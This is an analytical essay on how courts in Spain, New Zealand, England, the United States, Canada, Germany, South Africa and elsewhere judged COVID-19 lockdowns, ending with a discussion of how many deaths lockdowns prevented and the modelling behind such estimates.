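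The majority had a serious worry that a government could confine everyone, call it a mere limitation, and so avoid the vote in Congress that a state of exception requires beforehand. But requiring a state of exception is an odd remedy for people who care about liberty, because it allows the government to suspend the right. Limits on a right must be proportionate. By the majority's own account, once a right is suspended it protects people only as far as the 1981 law provides, although each act of enforcement must still be proportionate. A state of exception also lasts 60 days at most. The first state of alarm lasted about fourteen weeks, so the government would have had to declare a new state of exception or let people out sooner.

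On 27 October 2021 the Tribunal Constitucional (2021) ruled on the second state of alarm. It upheld the night curfews, which it regarded as limiting movement rather than suspending it. It annulled the six-month extension because Congress had approved the whole period at once without knowing which measures would apply. It also annulled the delegation of powers to the regional presidents. The vote was six to four. Balaguer Callejón (2021), a dissenting judge, wrote that the majority had contradicted its July ruling without justifying the change.

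On 5 November 2024, in a case about a Galician health law, the court declared the doctrine of its July 2021 ruling superseded. Under the Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 136/2024* (2024), the intensity of a restriction doesn't decide whether it is a suspension, and a state of alarm can restrict rights severely if it meets the constitution's other requirements. *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos* (Garrido López, 2026) explains that suspension is now a formal matter, and that the constitution's ordinary limits on restricting rights apply to emergency measures again. This is close to what González Rivas had argued. Cándido Conde-Pumpido, another of the 2021 dissenters, was the court's president by then.

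Two objections remain. In *De la limitación suspensiva a la limitación proporcional*, Porras Gómez (2026) calls the passage a prominent *obiter dictum*, a remark that isn't part of the decision itself, since the court didn't need to settle the point to decide the Galician case. In *¿A la tercera va la vencida?*, Villar Crespo (2025) objects that a state of alarm can now impose limits equivalent in substance to a suspension, as the 2021 majority had feared. A Spanish government could probably order the lockdown of 2020 again in the same way, but it would have to defend it as proportionate.

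### New Zealand: nine days without an order

New Zealand's government had the legal power to confine the population but at first failed to use it. From 26 March 2020, the prime minister and senior officials told everyone to stay at home and warned that the police would enforce this. But the only order in force, made on 25 March, closed non-essential premises and banned outdoor gatherings. On 3 April, the Director-General of Health signed the first order that required people to stay at home.

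Australian Emergency Law's *High Court of New Zealand rules on COVID restrictions* (2020) sets out three claims that Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer, brought. The first concerned those nine days. The second was that the Health Act 1956 didn't allow a nationwide lockdown, and the third was that the Director-General had wrongly let another ministry decide which businesses were essential.

On 19 August 2020, three High Court judges ruled in Borrowdale's favour only on the first nine days of the lockdown, when the requirement to stay at home was "justified, but unlawful" (Courts of New Zealand, *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health*, 2020). The judges had no doubt that the requirement was necessary and proportionate, but it was "not prescribed by law" (RNZ, 2020). According to the law firm Buddle Findlay's *Responding to COVID-19*, the Director-General could have imposed the full lockdown from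 the first day, and all the orders he signed were valid.

The court's declaration had little practical effect because it covered a period that had ended more than four months earlier, and the restrictions in force that August relied on a new Act. In 2021 the Court of Appeal dismissed Borrowdale's appeal on the points he had lost.

The lack of a signed order was more than a technicality, even though the same people would have stayed in the same houses if somebody had signed one. A signed order has a definite text, unlike several days of press conferences. A woman can read it to find out whether she may drive to her mother's house, and a court can use it to check whether the police have gone beyond it.

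The New Zealand judges were also less troubled than the Spanish majority by a broad ban with a list of exceptions. NZ Herald reported that they thought it reasonable and necessary to close all premises except those listed, because accidentally leaving a place off a list of closures could have had serious consequences if the virus spread widely.

### England: could ministers confine people who weren't infected?

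In England the government relied on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had amended in 2008. The Act lets magistrates order the isolation or quarantine of particular people who may be infected. It also lets ministers restrict "persons, things or premises" by regulation in response to a threat to public health, but those regulations may not put anyone in isolation or quarantine. Simon Dolan, a businessman, and two other claimants argued that Parliament could not have meant ministers to confine the whole country under such a law.

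The Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 1 December 2020, in *R (Dolan) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. It held that the Act's words were broad enough to cover everybody, and that Parliament had changed the Act after SARS to prepare for this kind of epidemic. It also held that an order to stay at home unless one had a reasonable excuse to leave was not isolation or quarantine. The court refused to hear the remaining grounds because it considered them unarguable or, since the first regulations were no longer in force, academic. Ministers used the same Act for later lockdowns.

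The courts in London and Wellington reached similar results by opposite reasoning. New Zealand's order of 3 April used a power to have "persons" isolated or quarantined, and the judges there accepted that "persons" could mean everyone in the country. The court in London found England's lockdown lawful partly because it was not quarantine.

As in Spain, ministers had chosen the route with less parliamentary control. Under the 1984 Act, they could make urgent regulations first and seek Parliament's approval within 28 days. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, another emergency law, they would have had seven days. The Court of Appeal found nothing unlawful in the choice.

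### Wisconsin and Michigan: who makes the rules?

In both American cases, Republican legislatures or private claimants challenged Democratic state governments, and the outcome depended on whether an official had taken over the legislature's work.

In Wisconsin, Andrea Palm, the head of the state health department, issued an order on 16 April 2020 requiring residents to stay at home until 26 May. She relied on a statute that lets the department act against communicable diseases. The legislature sued, and on 13 May the state's supreme court ruled against her by four votes to three in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*. The majority held that the order was a "rule", which in Wisconsin law means roughly a regulation that applies generally. An agency that makes a rule, even in an emergency, has to follow a procedure that lets a committee of legislators suspend it, and Palm hadn't done so. Her order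 was invalid because it applied to the general population; an order confining one infected man would not have been a rule.

The majority added that the statute did not authorise her to confine everyone, forbid travel and close businesses, whatever procedure she used. The dissenters thought it did, because its text allowed the department to do what was necessary against an epidemic. The ruling ended the order immediately, except for the closure of schools. Some bars opened that evening, while several cities and counties kept their own orders.

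Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, relied on two emergency statutes. A 1976 statute required the legislature's consent for an emergency to continue beyond 28 days, and the legislature consented only until 30 April 2020. A 1945 statute had no time limit and allowed the governor to issue "reasonable" orders that she considered necessary to protect life and property. Medical practices that had lost business under her restrictions sued in federal court, and that court asked the Michigan Supreme Court what state law allowed.

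The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on 2 October 2020 in *In re Certified Questions*. All seven judges agreed that Governor Whitmer could not extend the emergency under the 1976 Act after April. By four votes to three, they also struck down the 1945 Act because it gave the executive lawmaking power that was too broad, lasted too long and had hardly any standards to guide it. The dissenters thought that "reasonable" and "necessary" were sufficient standards. Michigan had lifted its stay-at-home order in June, so the ruling affected rules on masks, gatherings and businesses. The state health department soon reissued many of those rules under a different law.

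### Is an order to stay at home a form of detention?

In Europe, people could also challenge a lockdown by arguing that it amounted to detention. The European Convention on Human Rights protects personal liberty in Article 5 and freedom of movement in a later protocol that gives states more room to restrict it. The United Kingdom has never ratified the protocol, so its residents could not have relied on it.

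Article 5 allows a state to detain people only for a short list of purposes. Preventing the spread of infectious disease is one of them, but in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), a case about a man with HIV, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may detain an infected person for this purpose only as a last resort. A government would have struggled to show that detention was a last resort for each of several million people, most of them uninfected, and would have found it much easier to argue that its lockdown hadn't detained anyone.

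Cristian Terheş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, claimed that Romania's lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. It lasted 52 days, from 24 March to 14 May 2020, and people could leave home only for listed reasons. On 13 April 2021, seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared his application inadmissible. In *Cristian-Vasile Terheş v. Romania* (2021), the court explained that whether a measure deprives someone of liberty depends on its type, duration, effects and manner of implementation, taken together, and on its context. The lockdown applied to the whole population, in response to a danger that the authorities considered grave and urgent, and Terheş could still go out for the listed reasons. According to DW, the court also noted that the authorities hadn't watched him individually, that he didn't claim to live in a cramped space, and that he had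 kept some social contact. He had also said little about how the lockdown affected him in particular, the judges noted.

Most of these reasons concern how confined Terheş actually was, but the fact that the measure applied to the whole population does not. If the state orders a woman to stay in her flat, giving her neighbours the same order doesn't give her more room, and it may make her lonelier because nobody can visit her. Vox's lawyers made this point in Madrid by comparing lockdown with a light custodial sentence that offenders serve at home under Spanish criminal law. Those offenders may receive guests, which people under lockdown could not.

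Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the court, objected that the judges should have considered the complete lack of individual safeguards. A person detained in the ordinary way can demand a reason that applies to her and ask a judge to examine it. Romania's lockdown offered neither, and the court then faulted Terheş for not showing how a general rule had affected him individually. The reasoning is also in tension with *Austin v. United Kingdom* (2012), in which the police had held a crowd inside a cordon in London for hours. The court found no deprivation of liberty there either, but it said that a public-interest motive has no bearing on whether someone has been deprived of it.

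Officials can't use an order covering everyone to pick people out and lock them up, which is a good reason to fear a lockdown less than a wave of arrests. A defender of the decision could say that Article 5 exists mainly to prevent such targeting. That argument may make a general confinement easier to justify, but it has little bearing on whether it is confinement. The result was probably still right for Terheş, because he could go out for many ordinary purposes and nobody guarded him. Spanish children, who at first were not allowed even a daily walk, would have had a stronger case.

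Other courts agreed that lockdown was not detention. The English judges in *Dolan* thought there was no arguable case that it was. Spain's Tribunal Constitucional cited *Terheş* and held that the decree did not affect personal liberty, because it only narrowed the range of lawful journeys. In the same judgment, it held that freedom of movement had ceased to exist. These findings are consistent only if detention requires something more than losing that freedom, such as custody or individual supervision.

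### What difference did it make that the orders covered everyone?

None of these courts held that the state may never confine a whole population. The judges in Wisconsin and Michigan objected to an official doing it alone, and left the legislature free to take part. The claimants who won did so because the government had skipped a step: a prior vote in Spain, a signed order in New Zealand, a rule-making procedure in Wisconsin, and the legislature's continued consent in Michigan.

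The courts disagreed about the legal significance of confining people without assessing them individually. In Spain, the 2021 majority held that the order suspended rights rather than limiting them, partly because it bound everybody. The Wisconsin court classed the order there as a rule because it applied to everybody. Both decisions gave elected representatives more control. Judges in England and New Zealand saw no obstacle to a general order, because they read "persons" to include people whom nobody suspected of carrying the virus. The Strasbourg court counted the lack of individual assessment in the government's favour.

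They also differed in what a successful challenge achieved. Only the Wisconsin ruling let people out of their homes. Spain's ruling came nearly thirteen months after the first state of alarm had ended, and the court has since abandoned the doctrine behind it.

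## Did courts find the restrictions proportionate and even-handed?

Kimberley Taylor lived in Nova Scotia, and her parents lived in another Canadian province, Newfoundland and Labrador. Her mother died on 5 May 2020, the day after Newfoundland and Labrador closed its borders to non-residents. Taylor applied to go to the burial, and officials turned her down on 8 May. She asked them to reconsider, and they let her in on 16 May. The radio station CKOM reported that she felt it was too late by then to grieve properly with her family.

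Taylor and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association challenged the ban in court. It ended before her appeal was heard, so the provincial appeal court declined to rule. The Supreme Court of Canada thought the question too important to leave open. In *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador*, decided on 13 February 2026, all nine judges agreed that the ban had breached her rights and that the breach was justified.

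### Who could enter Newfoundland, and who couldn't

The ban was a blanket restriction on non-residents entering the province, not a lockdown of the people already there. According to Slaw's *Summaries Sunday* (2026), the province's chief medical officer still admitted residents, essential workers without symptoms, and people from certain towns on the border between Labrador and Quebec. Other people needed her approval in advance. York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* adds that students coming home and people visiting a critically or terminally ill relative could ask for approval, but Taylor's mother had already died.

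The province sorted travellers into these categories by how strong their reason for coming was, and used the ban to keep the total number down. The categories had little to do with who was infected. A Newfoundlander flying home from Toronto could carry the virus as easily as Taylor could. Only the essential workers had to be free of symptoms, and symptoms were a poor guide to infection.

Section 6 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives citizens the right to "enter, remain in and leave Canada". It also gives citizens and permanent residents the right "to move to and take up residence in any province". Neither phrase clearly covers a daughter who wants to visit another province for a funeral and then go home.

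The judges agreed that she had such a right but disagreed about which part of the section it came from. Five found it in both parts. Justices Kasirer and Jamal, joined by the Chief Justice, found it only in the second, because the French text gives a right to travel "dans tout le pays" (throughout the country). They thought the first part was about crossing Canada's international borders, since remaining somewhere does not involve moving. Justice Rowe found the right only in the first part and read the second as covering people who move house.

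On Rowe's reading, governments could keep permanent residents from visiting another province without breaching section 6. Double Aspect's *Moving Rights* (2026), a post on a Canadian constitutional law blog, sides with Kasirer and Jamal partly for this reason. It argues that international travel rights distinguish citizens from permanent residents, while both are free to live and work anywhere in the country. I find that persuasive, though it made no difference to Taylor, who was a citizen.

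### How the ban passed the test

Under section 1 of the Canadian Charter, a government may limit a right if it can show that the limit is reasonable. Judges decide this with the Oakes test, a proportionality test named after a 1986 case, and the government bears the burden of proof throughout.

The ban aimed to protect people in the province from illness and death caused by travellers bringing in the virus. That aim was clearly important, particularly there. Torys' *Supreme Court gives guidance on mobility rights and bilingual Charter interpretation* (2026) reports that the judges saw the population as unusually vulnerable and the province as short of the means to treat people if many fell ill at once. The ban was also clearly suited to its aim, because travellers who stay away can't bring the virus in.

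The main dispute was over milder measures. Before the ban, arrivals had to isolate for two weeks. Taylor's lawyers argued that the province could have kept that rule, tested arrivals, traced their contacts, and banned only those at higher risk. The trial judge, Justice Burrage, accepted that these measures would reduce cases but was not persuaded that they would reduce them as much as the ban, partly because some people would break isolation. The Supreme Court agreed, saying that the test doesn't require perfection and that judges mustn't apply it with hindsight.

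How much a few rule-breakers could matter depended on how many cases a province already had. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 visitors arrive each month, 1 in 500 is infected, and 1 in 20 breaks isolation. Ten infected people then arrive each month, and on average one of them breaks isolation every two months. In a province with thousands of cases, one more carrier would hardly change anything. But in spring 2020 Newfoundland could realistically hope to get rid of the virus, at least for a while, and one carrier might have brought it back.

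Whether something milder than a ban would have been enough depends on what the province was trying to achieve. Labelle Eastaugh raised this objection to the trial judge's reasoning in 2025, in *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights*. "Protecting people from illness and death" could mean cutting the risk of infection by 20% or by 90%. Isolation on arrival might have been enough to keep hospitals coping, but nothing milder than a ban would get cases as close as possible to zero. Labelle Eastaugh thinks the trial judge assumed the second aim without saying so, which ruled out milder measures before he considered them. Savulescu found the same difficulty in the rule of least restrictive means.

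I think the ban was still probably defensible. A government may reasonably aim for almost no cases when that is achievable and its hospitals are weak. But it should have to state this aim and explain why the extra safety justifies the harm the ban does. The province also didn't apply this aim strictly, since it let in residents and workers who could carry the virus too. With those people arriving, the extra danger from a few hundred mourners who agreed to isolate may have been small.

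At the last step, the majority weighed lives and health against temporary limits on movement, and found for the province. Burrage had written more bluntly at trial that Taylor's right "must give way to the common good". It isn't obvious that the majority's comparison was right for Taylor, because a burial happens only once and even a temporary ban can cause a mourner a permanent loss.

### What the court did with scientific uncertainty

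Burrage had relied on the precautionary principle, and several governments asked the Supreme Court to make it part of the Oakes test. The majority refused. BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026) explains that the judges thought the test already allowed for the same concerns, because courts defer to governments on complicated policies when the evidence is inconclusive.

The refusal matters because "the precautionary principle" can mean several different principles. Labelle Eastaugh borrows a list of four from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The weakest lets a state act without scientific certainty. Under the second, a state that regulates an activity should leave a margin of safety. The third would require the best available technology for any activity that might do serious harm, and the strongest would ban such activities. Under the last two, people can avoid the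 rule by showing that their activity carries no meaningful risk.

If a court applied the strongest version to travel, Taylor would have had to prove that her visit was safe, which hardly anyone could have done in May 2020. The Charter puts the burden of proof on the government, so the strongest version would reverse the Oakes test. Labelle Eastaugh would let courts use only the weakest version, which he thinks adds almost nothing to what they already do.

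He also separates uncertain events from unlikely ones. We don't know how a coin will land, but we know the odds, so we can work out what a precaution against heads is worth. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the odds are unknown. In the first weeks of the pandemic, officials didn't know the odds of many things, but the medical officer had some evidence on how well people kept to isolation. She estimated what would happen under each policy and decided that the remaining risk was too high. He argues that this was a judgement about how much risk to accept, and that calling it a principle makes it look like an obligation.

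The Supreme Court's majority avoided that mistake but still deferred to the government. It stressed that governments had to decide quickly, with little medical or scientific evidence, while deaths were rising. This reasoning is sound for April 2020, but a court that rules out hindsight still has to ask what the government knew each time it renewed a rule.

In January 2022, when many people had been vaccinated or had recovered, New Brunswick's government brought back lockdown measures. Labelle Eastaugh reports that it aimed to cut contacts by 30%, so that about 150 people would be in hospital instead of 220, because hospitals were short of staff. In 2020 the government had restricted people to protect them from a new disease. By 2022 it was restricting them, perhaps with good reason, to protect a health service from a disease that doctors understood much better. Labelle Eastaugh doubts that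 anyone would have accepted the same rules for an equally dangerous flu.

### Germany: ordinary standards and a generous court

In April 2021, Germany's parliament passed a law, known as the federal emergency brake, that automatically imposed restrictions in any district where a week's new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents. People had to stay in from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. unless they had a reason listed in the law, and a household could meet only one person from outside it. A district's restrictions ended when infections fell far enough, and the scheme expired on 30 June.

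On 5 May 2021, while the brake was still in force, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew, but said that this did not amount to a finding that the curfew was constitutional. On 19 November it found the curfew constitutional and rejected the complaints against both the curfew and the contact limits. It published that decision on 30 November, five months after the last curfew had ended. In a separate decision, it upheld the closure of schools.

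The headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) say that pandemic measures must meet the general standards for restricting rights "in every respect", so there was no softer test for emergencies. The court also held that the constitution protects the freedom to choose whom to meet, so a limit on visits to friends must be justified like any other restriction on rights.

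The Spanish argument over whether a lockdown limits a right or suspends it was much less likely to arise in Germany. *Constitutionalism and Emergency Rule* (Rosales, 2024) explains that the German constitution of 1949 lets the state restrict basic rights but not suspend them, and that no restriction may affect the essential content of a right. Its drafters were reacting to the Weimar Republic, whose presidents could suspend rights by decree and did so until little democracy was left.

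A strict standard can still be easy to meet if the court believes most of what the government says. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation that opposed the curfew, complains that the judges stressed parliament's wide latitude at almost every point. The judges asked whether parliament's assessment was justifiable rather than whether it was right, and the organisation says a great many things seem justifiable in a pandemic.

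The curfew is a good test of this complaint, because a person walking alone at 11 p.m. infects nobody. The law allowed solitary exercise until midnight but otherwise applied even to people walking alone. The curfew's main purpose was to stop people gathering in each other's homes. Police can see who is on the street more easily than they can count the guests in a living room. So the curfew restricted harmless behaviour to make a rule against riskier behaviour easier to enforce.

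The judges accepted that argument. I am less sure, since it would also support a curfew against almost anything people do indoors at night. The design of the law makes the curfew tolerable here. It applied only where infections were high, lifted automatically when they fell, and had an end date. A resident of Hamburg could look up the district's figures and work out when she would be free to go out, which nobody in Madrid could have done in March 2020.

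### South Africa: can a lockdown be irrational?

South Africa had one of the strictest lockdowns in the world, and in June 2020 a judge found most of its logic flawed. Reyno de Beer and a small campaign group had brought the case, *De Beer v Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs*. Judge Norman Davis of the High Court in Pretoria asked whether each rule was rationally connected to slowing the virus, not whether it was proportionate, which is a stricter test.

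He thought many did not. A family couldn't visit a dying relative, but up to fifty people could attend the funeral. (Newfoundland did the opposite, allowing visits to the dying but at first refusing to let Taylor come for a funeral.) A hairdresser had to stay at home without an income, while passengers in minibus taxis sat closer together than her customers would have in the salon. Davis declared the regulations invalid and gave the government two weeks to fix them before his order took effect.

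In July 2021 the Supreme Court of Appeal set the order aside, because Davis had not said which regulations failed and had decided points that the claimants hadn't properly raised. A government that loses a case has to know which regulations to change, not just that most of them failed.

I think a deeper problem with his method is that any list of exceptions will contain pairs that look absurd side by side, because governments make exceptions for what people need as well as for what is safe. Taxis were crowded, but without them nurses and shop workers could not get to work. A lockdown with no exceptions would be perfectly consistent and much crueller. Still, an odd pair is a reason to ask for an explanation, and Davis was right that the ban on visiting the dying needed a very good one.

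In *Esau v Minister of Co-Operative Governance and Traditional Affairs*, decided by the same appeal court in January 2021, the claimants said that an unlawful body, the National Coronavirus Command Council, had really been making the decisions. The court rejected that argument. The claimants also challenged particular rules, and the court asked whether those rules' limits on rights were justified, a question Davis had skipped. Neither case ended with the lockdown as a whole struck down.

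### America: from smallpox to church services

American judges began with a 1905 precedent, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*. Henning Jacobson, a pastor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had refused a smallpox vaccination that his city required, and a court had fined him five dollars. The US Supreme Court upheld the law and said that judges should strike down a health measure only if it had no real or substantial relation to public health, or if it plainly and beyond all question invaded constitutional rights.

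In spring 2020 many courts read this decision as permission for nearly any restriction. But it upheld a five-dollar fine, a much lighter burden than a month indoors, and it is older than most of the rules that American courts now use to protect individual rights. It established that a state may put some burdens on a healthy person for the sake of others, but not how heavy those burdens can be.

Most of the cases that reached the Supreme Court were about worship, and all were urgent requests to block a rule while the lawsuit continued. The court decided each of these four cases 5–4.

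| Case | Limit on worship | What other people could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *South Bay v. Newsom*, May 2020 (California) | 25% of the building's capacity, at most 100 people | Concerts and cinemas faced similar or stricter rules; supermarkets and offices had no such cap | Limit stays |
| *Calvary Chapel v. Sisolak*, July 2020 (Nevada) | 50 people | Casinos could fill to 50% of capacity | Limit stays |
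| *Roman Catholic Diocese v. Cuomo*, November 2020 (New York) | 10 or 25 people, depending on the zone | "Essential" businesses had no cap; theatres were shut | Limit blocked |
| *Tandon v. Newsom*, April 2021 (California) | Three households at a prayer meeting at home | Shops and hair salons could have people from more than three households | Limit blocked |

In *South Bay*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that elected officials should have broad latitude when the science is uncertain, and that unelected judges shouldn't second-guess them. He also thought California had treated churches like other places where people sit close together for a long time, such as lecture halls. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared churches with supermarkets and offices instead, and concluded that the state was discriminating.

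By November, Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the court, and the majority now sided against the restrictions. New York had limited services in its worst-hit areas to ten people, even in churches that seat hundreds. The majority pointed out that a nearby "essential" business, such as an acupuncturist or a campsite, could admit as many people as it liked. It said that even in a pandemic "the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten". The dissenters replied that customers at such businesses don't gather to sing together for an hour.

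In *Tandon*, the Supreme Court turned this into a rule. A state has to meet the most demanding test if it treats *any* comparable secular activity better than religion, and activities are comparable if they carry similar risks, whatever people's reasons for gathering. Justice Elena Kagan dissented. California had the same limit for every gathering in a private home, religious or not, and she thought a prayer meeting in a living room should be compared with a dinner party in one, not with a visit to a shop, which is bigger and where customers don't stay as long.

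Both sides said they were comparing risks, but they reached opposite results because nobody had measured the risk of a haircut against that of a Bible study. Without that evidence, the outcome depended on whether the judge or the state had to guess how the risks differed. After *Tandon*, the burden of showing a difference fell mostly on the state.

Equal treatment protects people only to the extent that the state leaves others free. If the woman in Leeds had lived in California, she could have used *Tandon* to hold a prayer meeting with three other households, but not a birthday party with the same guests. A state could also have satisfied the rule by closing shops and salons, without easing anyone's restrictions. But one real advantage of the rule is that politicians who have to give churches the same terms as businesses they value will think harder about whether the limit is needed.

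One federal judge, William Stickman, went much further in *County of Butler v. Wolf*. In September 2020 he ruled that Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order, its limits on gatherings and its closure of businesses that weren't "life-sustaining" were all unconstitutional. He refused to apply the deference of *Jacobson* months into an emergency. He also distinguished quarantine, which he said had a long history in America, from confining a whole population, a distinction most courts didn't make. He called population-wide lockdowns "nearly presumptively unconstitutional".

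An appeal court put his ruling on hold within weeks and never decided whether it was correct. By August 2021 the orders had expired and Pennsylvania's voters had amended the state constitution to limit the governor's emergency powers, so the court declared the case moot and set aside the ruling. The vote therefore gave Pennsylvanians more protection than the ruling did.

### The Melbourne towers

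Lockdowns normally spread the burden over everyone. On 4 July 2020, the government of Victoria, Australia, imposed an especially harsh one on about 3,000 residents of nine public housing towers in Melbourne where the virus was spreading. Three days earlier, the state had brought back stay-at-home orders in ten of the city's postcodes, but those let people go out for food or exercise. Tower residents couldn't leave their homes at all, and many had crowded flats with no outdoor space.

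The residents got no notice. The state's premier announced the confinement at an afternoon press conference, and police surrounded the buildings straight away. Health officials had agreed that morning that the towers should be locked down, but InDaily's *Victorian public housing lockdown ‘violated human rights’* (2020) reports that they expected to start the next day, to allow time to arrange food. The acting chief health officer, who had not advised the immediate start, had about fifteen minutes to read the directions, consider their effect on human rights and sign them.

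The confinement lasted five days for most residents, but two weeks for those at 33 Alfred Street, the worst-affected tower, because officials decided to treat everyone in the building as a close contact of a case. The longer confinement was something like a quarantine, except that officials judged people's exposure by their address.

Victoria's Ombudsman, Deborah Glass, investigated the lockdown. An ombudsman looks into complaints against officials and makes recommendations, but can't issue binding orders as a court can. Glass (2020), in *Investigation into the detention and treatment of public housing residents*, found that the lockdown had halted the rapid growth of cases, but that the detention on 4 July appeared to be contrary to law. According to the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Commission welcomes the Victorian Ombudsman’s report* (2020), the main reason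 was that locking people in at Alfred Street without notice or proper preparation was incompatible with their right to humane treatment while deprived of their liberty.

So her objection was to how the confinement began, and a day's delay would have met much of it. She did not say that the state had to test the residents before confining them. The government's own health officials had wanted that day even though they knew the serious argument against it, which is that notice gives people time to leave and take the virus with them.

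Glass thought that officials had put security before health, and doubted that police would have treated a block of luxury flats in the same way. Many of the residents were migrants or refugees, some of whom had fled countries where police at the door meant something worse than a lockdown. The contrast with the rest of Melbourne makes this case much harder to defend than a general lockdown. Neither the ministers who ordered the confinement nor most voters lived in the towers, so the usual pressure to keep it humane and short was missing.

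The government denied breaking the law or breaching anyone's rights. Glass had recommended an apology, but the housing minister responded that the intervention had saved lives, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. Nobody disputed that, but a lockdown that began on Sunday could also have saved lives. The government carried out some of her other recommendations and amended its public health law. In 2023 it agreed to pay A$5 million to settle a class action by the residents, without admitting liability. That is under A$1,700 for each person confined, before legal costs. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the detention was lawful.

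### Why did so few judges ask about the individual?

When courts upheld a restriction, they usually pointed out that it had an end date or had to be reviewed, and that it listed permitted reasons for going out. When they struck one down, it was often because the state had been stricter with one activity than with another. These protections are useful, but a healthy person could have all of them and still be confined to her home. Even an exemption normally depended on her reason for going out rather than on whether she was dangerous.

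Taylor came closest to getting an individual decision. Officials refused her request, then reconsidered and granted it. But they were weighing her bereavement, and the outcome didn't depend on evidence that she was free of the virus. The Supreme Court didn't require the province to offer her a way to show that she was.

One reason is that these courts judged the proportionality of the rule as a whole. They asked whether it did enough good to outweigh its harm, and a claimant's argument that he was never infected had little bearing on that, because everyone accepted that most people weren't. Another is that tests were scarce in spring 2020, so a judge who demanded proof of infection for each person confined would in practice have forbidden lockdowns. In *Jacobson*, the court had noted that a passenger who arrives on a ship with yellow fever aboard may have to stay in quarantine even if he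 seems healthy, though that passenger had a known risk of exposure that many people under lockdown did not.

The Supreme Court hinted at the opposite approach in its ruling on New York's churches, when the majority remarked that there was no evidence that the congregations in the case had spread the virus. The remark concerned groups rather than individuals, and only religious groups benefited from it. But it suggests how a court might reason once better information exists. A state that has traced outbreaks for eight months should know something about where they start, and a congregation with no record of spreading the virus can fairly ask why it is under the same limit as the others.

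Legislation provided the clearest case of restrictions depending on facts about the individual. Germany's emergency brake allowed the government to make exceptions for people who were probably immune, and in May 2021 the government exempted vaccinated and recovered people from the curfew and the contact limits. A vaccinated man in Cologne could then go for a walk at midnight. A neighbour who had neither been vaccinated nor recovered was very probably not infected either, but had to wait for a vaccination appointment or for the district's infection figures to fall.

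## How many deaths did lockdowns prevent?

Whether a lockdown did more good than harm depends first on how many deaths it prevented. Estimates of the share of COVID-19 deaths that lockdowns prevented in the spring of 2020 range from 0.2% to about 96%. Researchers disagree about how many people would have died without lockdowns, and often about what counts as a lockdown, though they mostly agree about how many people died.

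### Why it is hard to tell

Comparing deaths before and after a lockdown order counts the effects of voluntary caution as effects of the order. Many people were already staying at home. In the United States, visits to shops and restaurants fell sharply before most of the orders took effect, and British ministers had asked people to limit their contacts a week before they made it compulsory. People might also have become more cautious as the news got worse, even without an order.

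Governments also tended to combine several measures. By 30 May 2020, 118 of 149 countries had closed schools, workplaces and public transport and restricted gatherings and movement, according to a 2023 evidence review published by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science (Murphy, Lim and colleagues, *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19*). If a government closes schools on Monday and bars on Wednesday, orders everyone home on Friday, and then sees infections fall, nobody can tell from that country alone which measure was responsible.

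Governments also tended to act when deaths were rising. *Law, Ethics and Lockdowns* (Keown and Paton, 2023), a paper critical of lockdowns, explains that this can mislead researchers in both directions. People who die of COVID-19 typically die about three weeks after infection, so deaths keep rising for a while after even a perfect lockdown, and a naive comparison would suggest that the lockdown was killing people. But if a government acts just as a wave is peaking, the same comparison credits the lockdown with a fall that would have happened anyway.

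### Three million deaths averted

The most famous estimate comes from members of the Imperial College team behind Report 9. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated that government measures in 11 European countries had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, with a 95% range of 2.8 to 3.5 million. About 129,000 people in those countries had died by then. If the estimate is right, the measures prevented 96% of the deaths that would otherwise have happened.

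They worked backwards from deaths. If about 1% of infected people die, and they die about three weeks after infection, then 100 deaths today imply roughly 10,000 infections three weeks ago. Repeating this for every day gives a curve of infections, and they estimated R from how fast it rose or fell. By this method, R averaged 3.8 before any measures and 0.66 by early May. Other teams got similar values for the same period using hospital records in France and reported cases in Germany, so there is little doubt that R fell a long way.

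To estimate how many people would have died without the measures, Flaxman and colleagues ran the model again with R kept at its starting value. This gave 3.2 million deaths across the 11 countries. If about 1% of infections were fatal, more than four in five of the countries' 375 million people would have caught the virus by spring. Flaxman and colleagues call this scenario "illustrative only". They say that people would have changed their behaviour even without government measures, which makes the estimate of 3.1 million deaths prevented too high, though they also left out the extra deaths that full hospitals would have caused.

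The number spread more widely than those qualifications. *The coronavirus response*, an article on how governments and the media used such models, reports that readers had opened the paper 250,000 times by June 2020. The Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

The paper's other well-known result is that lockdown by itself reduced R by 81% (75% to 87%). This leaves very little of the fall in R to be explained by school closures, bans on events or people's own caution, and much of this estimate comes from the way the model works. In the model, R can change only in sudden steps, on days when a government introduces a measure. Suppose that people gradually go out less over three weeks, so that R falls steadily from 3.8 to 0.7. The model has to fit this as one or more sudden drops on the dates of government measures. It also allows the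 effect of a country's last measure to differ from country to country, while every other measure has the same effect everywhere. The last measure was usually the lockdown, so the model could attribute to lockdown any fall in R that the other measures didn't explain. Yet even in Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, the model puts R below 1.

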